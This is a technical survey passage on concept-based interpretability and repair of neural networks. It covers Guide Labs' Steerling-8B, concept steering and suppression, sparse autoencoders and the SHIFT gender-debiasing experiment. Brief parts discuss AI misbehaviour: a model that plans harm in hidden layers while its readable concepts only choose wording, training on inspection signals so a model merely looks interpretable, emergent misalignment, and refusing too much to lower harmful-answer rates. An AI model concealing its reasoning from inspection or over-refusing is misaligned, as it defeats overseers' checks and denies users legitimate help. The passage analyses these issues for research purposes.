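For a passage with three tokens scoring 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, this would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.838. One high score is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn on its own which words express the concept. The loss counts every unlabelled concept as absent, although the labelling program may have missed it.

For the reconstruction loss, the program calculates the named part using the labels in place of the scores and subtracts it from $h$. The unnamed part should match what remains, leaving nothing for the residual. The independence loss penalises covariance between the named and unnamed parts. It can detect only linear relationships, so it could miss a more complicated overlap.

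These losses don't prevent leakage, because the language-modelling loss also affects the named scores. Guide Labs addresses this with teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted named part with the one calculated from the labels. Early in training this happens at every step, so the last layer first learns from the labels, much as the head does in Koh and colleagues' independent training. By the end of the main training run, it happens at half of the steps.

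New text has no labels when the model is in use, so the company reduced teacher forcing to zero during a second, shorter run. By the end of that run, the last layer was learning only from predicted scores, which could allow leakage to develop. The named and unnamed parts had also begun to overlap more in the last third of the main run. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the decline in teacher forcing and to a training schedule that masked too much of the text. A revised independence loss and a gentler masking schedule reduced the overlap in the second run.

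### How much the concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues track four measures. The third column shows the results after the second training run, and the last column shows the results after training to follow instructions.

| | After main run | After second run | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
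| Concept contribution, 0 to 1 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Name alignment, 1 to 5 | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the units detect their concepts, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. The labelling program assigned about eight concepts to each passage in its own test. If the loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

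Concept contribution measures how much of the logit comes from concepts rather than the residual:

$$\frac{|\hat k^\top W_y|+|\hat u^\top W_y|}{|\hat k^\top W_y|+|\hat u^\top W_y|+|\varepsilon^\top W_y|}$$

The formula counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a score of 0.876 doesn't mean that named concepts explain 87.6% of an output. A model could score 1 without using any named concept. Large contributions that cancel out also raise the score. If the named concepts add 5.0 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 4.8 and the residual adds 0.3, the score is 0.97, even though the residual supplies more than half of the final 0.5.

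Name alignment is better evidence of whether the names fit. A program finds the tokens that a concept's direction raises most, and a language model rates how well they match the concept's name. The average rating of 3.77 suggests that most directions are related to their names. Name alignment does not measure when a unit is active, so a unit with a high rating could still promote football words in passages about something else.

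### What people thought of the names

Guide Labs also tested the concept names with people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers collected words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, as borderline in 27%, and as incoherent or noisy in 17%.

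Eight people then rated different names for 34 of the word lists, without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' list | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did better than the human-written ones, and the raters gave neighbouring concepts low ratings, which shows that they were not accepting everything plausible. But the words came from labelled text, not from Steerling's units, so the study supports the names of the concepts in the list without showing whether a unit in the model detects the concept it was trained on. Madsen and colleagues add that the study doesn't confirm each concept individually.

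### Adding a concept

Steerling's main steering method acts earlier than a case correction, which overwrites the concept score itself. It adds the concept's direction to the transformer's hidden layers, at every position that is still masked:

$$h_t^{(l)}\leftarrow h_t^{(l)}+\gamma\,\frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert}\qquad\text{for every layer } l\ge L_{\text{inj}}$$

The strength $\gamma$ varies by concept so that the direction's largest effect on any token's logit has a fixed size. Later layers transform the added direction before it reaches the concept module, and the named scores, the unnamed scores and the residual may all change. The exact split therefore can't predict what steering will do, although it can show afterwards how the contributions changed. Researchers can steer other language models in a similar way, using directions they find after training. Guide Labs argues for its own method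 on the grounds that Steerling's directions are weights the model already uses, so nobody has to estimate them.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested steering on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each. A language model rated how strongly the generated text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen calls prompting "often unreliable", but the results table doesn't include prompting.

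Madsen and colleagues compared the two on 72 random concepts. For prompting, they put the concept's name and description before the text. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main run, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
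| After main run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second run, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, and prompting had the better combined score. For about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, the named unit stayed inactive no matter how strongly the researchers steered. They concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such steering, which was absent from its training.

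The second run therefore included steering practice on about 400 million tokens, each with a concept label. One added loss trained the unit to become active when the program injected its direction, and another trained the model to choose words typical of the concept. In a smaller test, the combined score was 1.088 without this practice and 1.189 with it, and general benchmark results hardly changed. The finished model scored 1.148, about the same as prompting had achieved before the second run, so prompting may work just as well for someone who only wants text about a certain topic.

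The practice also makes name alignment a less independent test, because rewarding words typical of a concept trains the model on something close to what the test measures. The effect was probably small, since alignment was already 3.73 before the second run.

### Removing a concept

Suppressing a concept is harder than adding one. The obvious way is to subtract its direction from the output. If $a_c[v]$ is the direction's effect on the logit of token $v$, the new logit is

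$$\ell_v-s\,a_c[v]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the suppression. This works for tokens with a positive effect. But the direction also lowers the logits of many other tokens, and subtracting a negative number raises them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* illustrates this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Subtracting the concept suppressed "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin", as intended, but it also promoted "problem", "breakpoints" and fragments of computer code. These happen to lie on the opposite side of the concept's direction, but have no special connection with a lack of publishing.

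Suppose that the direction adds 4 to "Publisher" and subtracts 2 from "problem". With a strength of 3, subtraction lowers "Publisher" by 12 and raises "problem" by 6, which could be enough to put "problem" into sentences where it makes no sense. Guide Labs' remedy is to subtract only positive effects:

$$\ell_v-s\,\max(0,\,a_c[v])$$

The logit for "Publisher" still falls by 12, but the logit for "problem" now stays the same. The probability of "problem" may still rise a little, because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1. The full method also pushes the hidden layers away from the concept.

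The remedy leaves another side effect because it subtracts the same amount from a token wherever the token might appear. Suppressing publishing should therefore also make "Penguin" less likely in an article about Antarctica. Guide Labs also acknowledges that some concepts still overlap, since the final list merged only those with very similar names and descriptions. A model with one concept suppressed may express much the same idea through related concepts, as the retrained bird classifier did when "sea" replaced "lake".

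Nguyen describes a more direct way to suppress a concept, which is to remove its contribution in the concept module. In his example, the concept is landlord-tenant law, and the prompt is about a landlord who won't return a deposit. This edit matches the exact split, but it leaves the unnamed concepts and the residual in place, and either could carry information about the same law.

### How capable the model is

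Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, Steerling averaged 51.6%. The other models' averages ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling's average is about 11% lower than that mean, in line with the company's statement that it comes within roughly 10%.

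The gap was wider after instruction training. Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, about 26% lower than the average of 45.4% for five comparable models. It beat only LLaMA2 7B, which averaged 27.9%.

Neither comparison shows how much the named concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in data, computing power and, in most cases, basic design. Some of Steerling's weaknesses came from choices unrelated to concepts. The main run included too little mathematics and code, and it masked too much text in its later stages, which lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test to 29.8%. The second run raised the score to 46.4%.

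A better test is to train pairs of models that differ only in the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for diffusion models and for ordinary models that write from left to right. The models with the module performed slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with computing power. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same benchmark results within pairs of models at three sizes. One reason to expect little effect in larger models is that the number of concepts stays fixed as the model grows, so the module's share of the weights shrinks. The module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights and 4% in Steerling.

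The runs in the later paired study used between $6\times10^{18}$ and $3\times10^{20}$ calculations, a factor of about 50. The range reaches the company's "three orders of magnitude" only if Steerling itself, which used $7.6\times10^{22}$, is included. The trend from the smaller models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72). This checks the trend for models with concepts, but it doesn't measure the difference between Steerling and an equally large model without them.

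### From 80% to 29% harmful answers

Guide Labs makes its boldest claim for repair through concepts in *Alignment Without Retraining*, a March 2026 post. The researchers gave Steerling prompts from the public WildGuard dataset about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. Concept control reduced the share of prompts that led to harmful answers from 80% to 29%. They report that this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

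The fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model of similar size, not Steerling. It had different training data and may have started with a different rate of harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't show that concept control works better than fine-tuning when both are applied to the same model.

Concept control also combines two methods. One finds the concepts active during a harmful answer and suppresses them, similar to the repairs in earlier sections. The other records the pattern of concept scores for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and copies it over the scores for a harmful prompt. This makes the model refuse without anyone needing to know which concept caused the harm, or even what any of the concepts mean. The post attributes the 29% to the combination in one place and to both approaches in another, so it is unclear how much suppression achieved alone.

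A model can also achieve a low rate of harmful answers by refusing too much, and refusing every prompt would reduce the rate to zero. The text of the post doesn't say how often the model refused harmless prompts or how many prompts were tested. Copying a refusal pattern onto harmful prompts also requires some way to recognise them, and a real system would make mistakes at that step. A fair test would fine-tune Steerling itself and compare both versions on harmful and harmless prompts. Guide Labs calls the result an initial evaluation and acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

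### Whether the names have causal force

Simulus objected to Steerling's design in *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Steerling's training rewards scores that match readable labels. Simulus thinks this could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training can improve the signals without improving what they are supposed to measure.

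*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues for building concepts in from the start. Methods that look for concepts after training can find information that the model contains but never uses, and the features they find can change with the random starting point. In Steerling, the concepts lie on the path to the output, and the list of names is fixed before training. The company claims only that certain questions about the model have exact answers, not that the whole model is understandable.

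The split answers the strictest form of the objection. Changing a named score while holding the other parts fixed changes the logits by a known amount, so the concepts have a causal effect on the output. The steering results also give the names some support. Steering raised the average score for how strongly text expressed a randomly chosen concept from 0.033 to 1.072, which would be very unlikely if the directions had nothing to do with their names.

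But this effect comes at the last step, after the transformer has computed $h$, and the design doesn't require the earlier layers to reason in terms of the named concepts. A model could work out a harmful plan in those layers and use the concept module only to choose the words. Removing a concept from the module might then change the wording but not the plan. To test for this, researchers could suppress a concept that a problem depends on, let the model answer in words unrelated to that concept, and check whether the answer is still correct.

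## Editing networks whose units were named only after training

Guide Labs built the concepts into Steerling-8B before training. Most networks already in use have no named units, and rebuilding them around a bottleneck would be expensive and might lower their accuracy. Researchers have therefore looked for concepts inside trained networks and tried to repair the networks through them. But nothing in a trained network forces its answer to depend on those concepts.

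### Moving the activity to match a correction

Laguna and colleagues make case corrections in ordinary image classifiers. They pick a middle layer, whose activity for an image is a list of numbers $z$. The later layers, $g$, compute the answer from $z$. On a small set of images with concept labels, they train a probe $q$, a small and usually linear model that predicts the concepts from $z$. Overwriting the probe's output would achieve nothing, because the network doesn't use it. So they search for new activity $z'$ that is close to the original but from which the probe would predict the corrected concepts $c'$:

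$$\min_{z'}\;\lambda\,L_C\big(q(z'),c'\big)+\lVert z'-z\rVert$$

The later layers then compute a new answer, $g(z')$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the activity fit the correction more closely but allows a bigger change.

To see how this can fail, suppose the layer has two units with outputs $a=2$ and $b=1$, and the probe's score for a seabird beak is $3a+4b-12$. The score is −2, so the probe predicts no beak. The smallest change that raises the score to 3 gives $a=2.6$ and $b=1.8$. But if the later layers compute the waterbird score as $4a-3b$, that score is 5 both before and after the correction. The layer contains the information about the beak, but the network's answer depends on a different combination of the two outputs.

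Something like this may have happened with chest X-rays. The network had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 more specific labels taken from radiologists' reports. Correcting concepts in the ordinary network did not improve its answers, although it did help on photographs of animals and on CIFAR-10, where CLIP had supplied the concept labels.

Laguna and colleagues deal with this by fine-tuning the later layers on corrected activity. They minimise the label loss $L_Y(g(z'),y)$ and leave the earlier layers unchanged, so the probe remains valid. After this training, corrections visibly improved the X-ray network, and helped it more than they helped a concept bottleneck model. Even without corrections, the tuned network had an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. The X-ray task suited corrections,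 though, because knowing which specific findings are present is nearly enough to tell whether there is any finding at all.

The method is most attractive when the concept list is incomplete. On artificial data where the concepts didn't fully determine the answer, the ordinary networks did better than the concept bottleneck model, and they kept that advantage after fine-tuning. Corrections made a post-hoc concept bottleneck model worse on the same data. The method also needs few labels. In a simpler artificial task, corrections still helped when the researchers cut the labelled set to 0.5% of its original size. But each correction applies to only one image.

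### Editing a readable copy

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, try to turn edits to concepts into permanent changes to an ordinary network. Their method, CBM-HNMU, builds a small concept model that imitates the network, edits that model, then trains the network to imitate the edited version.

The program starts by finding classes that the network often confuses, such as two kinds of flower. It extracts image patches that matter to the network's middle layers and uses CLIP to score how well they match concepts, which are phrases written by GPT-3.5. A linear layer then learns to reproduce the network's outputs for the confused classes from these scores. The program uses labelled validation images to look for concepts that lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of a wrong one, and it sets the weights of the most harmful concepts to zero.

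The last step is knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The edited concept model provides the targets for the confused classes, and a frozen copy of the original network provides the targets for all other classes to limit the damage to them. If the original gave the confused classes a combined probability of 0.7, the edited concept model only affects how that 0.7 is divided among them.

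Accuracy improved for all three main architectures on all five datasets, by about one point on average. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 80.92% to 83.56%. Xiong and colleagues also repeated the procedure but deleted concepts at random. The table combines those results with the accuracy of the unedited networks.

| Data and network | Unedited | Random deletion | Chosen deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
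| Flowers, NFResNet50 | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
| Flowers, ViT-Small | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| Birds, NFResNet50 | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| Birds, ViT-Small | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| Aircraft, NFResNet50 | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| Aircraft, ViT-Small | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Random deletion beat the unedited network every time, though Xiong and colleagues describe it as performing poorly. It gained 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.72 for the chosen concepts, so about two-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on which concepts the program deleted. Some of the improvement may come from further training on the validation images. In three networks trained on flowers, 52 of the 144 test errors that the procedure fixed involved none of the confused classes, which fits this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same validation images would have settled the question,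 but the main comparisons don't include it.

The names are also imprecise. In the paper's main example, the network mistook a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the program deleted the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike of plants such as arums, and neither flower has one. The name is therefore wrong, though the deleted unit may well have responded to something misleading in the middle of the flower.

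When the researchers edited all classes at once, results got much worse, and the concept model imitated the network much less accurately. The method therefore seems to suit small repairs to a few confused classes. The researchers did not test whether it can remove a known shortcut. The repaired network also has no named units, so inspecting it requires building another concept model.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

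A probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no list. It takes a layer's activity $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few features:

$$x=\sum_i f_i\,v_i+b+\varepsilon,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active on the current input, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. An encoder computes the $f_i$ from $x$, and a decoder holds the directions. Training minimises

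$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activity accurately while keeping most features at zero. There are usually many more features than units in the layer. This is an attempt to undo the sharing of units that Elhage and colleagues studied.

Suppose a layer of the waterbird network has two units. "Webbed feet" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 1.5, "water background" has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 0.5, and the error is (0, 0.1). Ignoring the constant, the activity is

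$$1.5\,(0.6,\,0.8)+0.5\,(1,\,0)+(0,\,0.1)=(1.4,\;1.3)$$

Deleting the water feature leaves (0.9, 1.3). Switching off the whole first unit would leave (0, 1.3) and also remove much of the evidence for webbed feet. Editing one feature can therefore be more precise than editing one ordinary unit.

The features still need names, which people or language models usually supply by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and at what changes when they remove it. As in Steerling, the fact that the sum is exact is not evidence that the names are right. Editing a feature also leaves the error unchanged, so any trace of the concept in the error remains.

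### Rescaling a classifier's weights

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses these features for permanent edits to image classifiers. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the answer in ResNet-18, a standard image network, which he had fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of object. His version allows negative feature values. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from number $j$ in that layer to class $i$, and $c_j$ is the size of feature $l$'s direction at position $j$, the edited weight is

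$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\cdot\max\big(0,\;1\pm\alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign strengthens it. The strength $\alpha$ can take any value, so the edit can be partial.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and hardly affected the other nine classes. Results were similar in a vision transformer, a different type of network. On CIFAR-100, where more classes share features, the side effects were larger. But making a classifier fail on churches is easy, since an engineer could simply delete its "church" output.

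A more informative test involved a feature for towers, which was active on both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, probably because the network also recognises churches by other features, such as stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, so the network had apparently learned to treat towers as evidence against a chain saw. Flovik doesn't test whether such edits improve accuracy on data where a shortcut fails.

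The formula is also less precise than deleting a feature. It shrinks the weights on every unit that the feature uses, which weakens the contributions of other features that use those units too. In the two-unit example, suppressing "water background" with $\alpha=1$ sets all weights on the first unit to zero, which removes the 0.9 from webbed feet as well as the 0.5 from water.

Two other methods did about as well at suppressing a class. One used the same autoencoder features to steer the network's activity as it ran. The other was a version of ROME, which was designed to rewrite single facts in language models. It calculates a weight change from one example and uses no named features. Flovik argues that his method has other advantages because it is permanent, adds no computation when the network runs, and shows how strongly each class depends on a feature.

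### Choosing neurons without naming them

Some maintenance requires knowing which units matter, but not what they mean. *NeuSemSlice* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each neuron contributes to recognising each class and groups the important ones together. In one test, the researchers trained ResNet101 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then had it learn the other five. Ordinary retraining reduced accuracy on the old classes from 96.9% to zero. When they froze the important neurons and trained only the rest, accuracy was 97.1% on the old classes and 82.5% on the new ones, where ordinary retraining reached 85.9%.

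They also did the reverse, training only the important neurons to correct errors on 1,000 images altered to fool the network. This involved 61.49% of the weights on average and did slightly better on the altered images than training all the weights. Accuracy on newly altered images often remained very low. The groups are useful for protecting or updating what a network has learned about a class, but they don't show whether the network recognises that class by its shape or its background.

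### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best evidence that a network can be repaired through features named after training comes from a language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

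The training set contained no exceptions to the shortcut, so a reweighting method such as CBDebug would have had no examples to upweight. SHIFT, a procedure from Marks and colleagues, instead relies on a person's judgment about what should matter.

Their classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with sparse autoencoders at several points in each layer. To avoid deleting every feature in turn, they estimated the effect of each deletion from the slope of the loss $m$:

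$$\text{change in loss}\approx-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

A slope measured at one point can be misleading if the loss is curved, so the researchers combined slopes from ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They found 67 features that strongly affected the classifier's answers. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Many of these related to gender, such as one that promoted language associated with women. The researchers set all 55 to zero, and in one version they then trained the classifier further on the original biased data.

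The gender column below shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, with "nurse" counting as a match for women and "professor" for men. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier built on concept scores | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Deletion of 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
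| Deletion and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, even though the repair used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining didn't bring the shortcut back, although it had in the bird classifier, where "sea" replaced "lake". A likely reason is that the person had deleted dozens of features at once, which left little information about gender for retraining to use.

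The same procedure failed with ordinary neurons, because the person could interpret almost none of them. The researchers then used the balanced test data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender shortcut. Even with this unfair advantage, removing them raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%. Removing 55 autoencoder features picked in the same way gave 62.9%, less than the 76.0% reached when the person chose the features. Ranking features by their individual effects may miss how they work together.

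This was still an easy case in some ways. Most people can recognise language about gender and know that a model shouldn't use it to predict someone's profession. The model was also tiny, and there were only two professions. Later work has mostly refined the method on the same dataset. *Decoding Dark Matter*, a 2024 paper on specialised autoencoders, reports better results from training the autoencoder on the subject at hand, partly because its features capture some of what a general one leaves in its reconstruction error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a faster way of choosing features needs fewer of them than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially in large models. Neither result shows that a person could find a subtler shortcut, such as one in medical records.

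### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Marks and colleagues deleted features after the classifier had learned to use them. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to stop a language model from learning the unwanted rule in the first place. They look for directions in the model's activity that correspond to unwanted concepts, using sparse autoencoders or a simpler statistical method. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activity $h$. For perpendicular directions $v_j$ of length 1, this means

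$$h'=h-\sum_j\langle h,v_j\rangle\,v_j$$

While the directions are removed, the model can't reduce its loss by using the concepts, so it has to learn another way to fit the examples. After fine-tuning, the model runs with nothing removed.

One of their tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Blocking the relevant directions during fine-tuning made such answers about ten times rarer, without making the model worse at the task it was being trained for. Because the training data stayed the same, this approach could help when nobody can collect examples that separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one.

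This operation removes more than deleting an autoencoder feature does. In the two-unit example, it would subtract everything along the water direction and leave (0, 1.3), while deleting the feature leaves (0.9, 1.3). Someone also has to recognise the unwanted concept before fine-tuning, or discover it by running a first round of fine-tuning.

### Locating a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) tests the assumption that researchers should edit a fact in a language model at the place where the model stores it. A common way to locate a fact is to add noise to the words that name its subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restore the original activity one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, researchers take that layer to be important for storing the fact.

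Hase and colleagues compared these results with how well they could overwrite each fact by changing weights at different layers. The layers that seemed to store a fact were not reliably better places to change it. Which layer they edited predicted success far better than the localisation result did. Localisation helped only a little in one variant of the editing task.

A likely explanation is that the two experiments test different things. Restoring activity shows where information is sufficient to produce the answer, while an edit succeeds if it can override that information anywhere on the way to the output. So for repairs through named units, finding a concept in a layer is not enough reason to edit it there. Marks and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring how the edit itself changed the classifier's answers.

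### Autoencoder features against prompts

*AxBench* (2025) compared autoencoder features with simpler ways of steering a language model to write about a chosen concept. According to *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the model receives an ordinary instruction, and the steering method has to work the concept into the answer. A language model then gives the answer three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept gets zero.

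Simple baselines beat the autoencoder features. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than either the features or LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. This is a serious problem for using the features to control what a model writes about.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features did badly partly because they had the wrong names. The original comparison used names written by language models. They instead took names from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's words that activated it, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, required some sign that the feature affected the output, and selected the 50 best matches. To steer the model, they fixed the feature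 at a high value, rebuilt the activity and added the autoencoder's error back.

With these names, steering Gemma 2 roughly matched AxBench's LoRA result on several forums but did worse than prompting. Dropping the requirement that a feature affect the output made little difference, so features that were active on a topic usually promoted it too.

The comparison favours the features in some respects. The researchers chose concepts that had a good feature, while a user may want a concept that has none. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier to express. But Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between the two methods' concept scores nearly closed, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. They still regard steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful in research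 than in a finished product.

These results are compatible with the profession experiment because the tasks are different. AxBench measures how well a method adds a topic to generated text, which instruction-trained models already do well when asked. Marks and colleagues removed evidence used by a classifier that takes no instructions. A better test of feature-based repair would compare deleting features with fine-tuning and prompting on the same unwanted behaviour in the same model.

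### Whether features keep their meaning

Two autoencoders trained on the same activity can learn different features, so a catalogue of named features from one may not fit the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs that differed only in their random starting points. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. The size of the overlap depended on the type of autoencoder. A catalogue is therefore one useful way to describe a layer, and a concept's absence from it doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

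The effect of an edit can be more stable than the features it acts on. Flovik trained ten autoencoders from different starting points for his image classifier. The features varied from one autoencoder to another, but suppressing the main feature for a class had a consistent effect. That classifier had only ten classes, each with one dominant feature, so finer concepts in a large language model may well be less stable.

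The network itself can also change. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders trained on a base language model to the version fine-tuned for conversation. The autoencoders reproduced the fine-tuned model's activity well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B. Brief further training largely repaired the Gemma autoencoder. Accurate reproduction makes it plausible that the features still mean the same thing, but doesn't prove it, because the sum of the features can remain accurate even if one becomes active on different texts or affects the answer differently.

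Even in an unchanged network, a unit's name can depend on the examples used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier work on the language model BERT in which the same neuron seemed to have different meanings on different datasets. Someone who plans to delete a "gender" feature from a medical model should therefore check that the name fits when the model processes medical records.

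## What named units cost compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an ordinary network takes labelled examples and computing time. Repairing a network through named units also takes concept labels and the time of people who understand the subject, and someone has to name the units and check whether the names still fit. The network loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete.

The survey by Knab and colleagues describes the designs in detail but doesn't benchmark them, so it gives no typical figure for any of these drawbacks. Averaging the published results wouldn't give a reliable figure either. According to the survey, many papers report accuracy without accounting for the number of concepts, which favours models with more of them. More than 80% of the papers work only with images, and few include user studies. Those that do often test whether the names make sense to people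 rather than whether people can use them to fix a model.

### Labelling and checking concepts

Labelling every attribute in every CUB photograph took about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers, while an ordinary classifier needs only one species label per photograph. Giving every bird of a species the same 112 labels reduces the attribute labels to 22,400 values, though some are then wrong for individual birds.

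Models such as CLIP can supply the labels instead. Knab and colleagues caution that this may only replace one requirement with another, because the user then needs a pretrained model that covers the subject. People also still have to label some images to check the units. If a unit is right about 90% of the time, it takes roughly 140 labelled images to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points. Checking 112 units this way would take more than 15,000 judgments. Someone who wants to edit only "water background" can start with that unit, so a small repair requires much less checking than a whole model.

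### Accuracy and the residual channel

The loss in accuracy depends mostly on how complete the concept list is. It ranged from zero on the knee X-rays to 18 points on CIFAR-100 for Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model, and a residual channel recovered 16 of those points.

For that model, a little algebra shows what the residual costs in return. Let $f(x)$ be the network's embedding of an image, $C$ the concept directions, $W$ the weights on the concepts and $R$ the weights of the residual. Leaving out constants, the class scores are

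$$W\,C\,f(x)+R\,f(x)=(WC+R)\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear last layer with weights $WC+R$. With the residual, the model can compute anything that an ordinary last layer could, but the names describe only part of the calculation. Without the residual, the weights must have the form $WC$. If there are fewer concepts than numbers in the embedding, some last layers can't be written in this form, possibly including the most accurate one.

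Testing such a model still requires images where the shortcut fails. Anyone who has enough of these images could instead refit the ordinary last layer on them.

### Refitting the last layer without names

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the usual way, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set in which every group is equally common. To build this set, they keep every image from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. They repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights drops features that don't help, and its strength is the only setting they tune.

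The table compares this with ordinary training and two other methods. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight during training to the groups on which the network does worst. Just Train Twice looks for the exceptions itself by training a first network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong.

| Method | Group labels it uses | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
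|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | Validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Refitting one layer did about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all training images. Refitting lowered average accuracy by about four points on both datasets, because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut usually works in that data.

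The method works because the network had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by placing the birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on standard Waterbirds images scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary test photographs and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network that had never trained on a mismatched bird and background scored 94% on grey, although its worst-group accuracy on ordinary photographs was 38.4%. They also found that the network's output for a photograph was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The invented waterbird model also uses such a sum, but gives the background too much weight.

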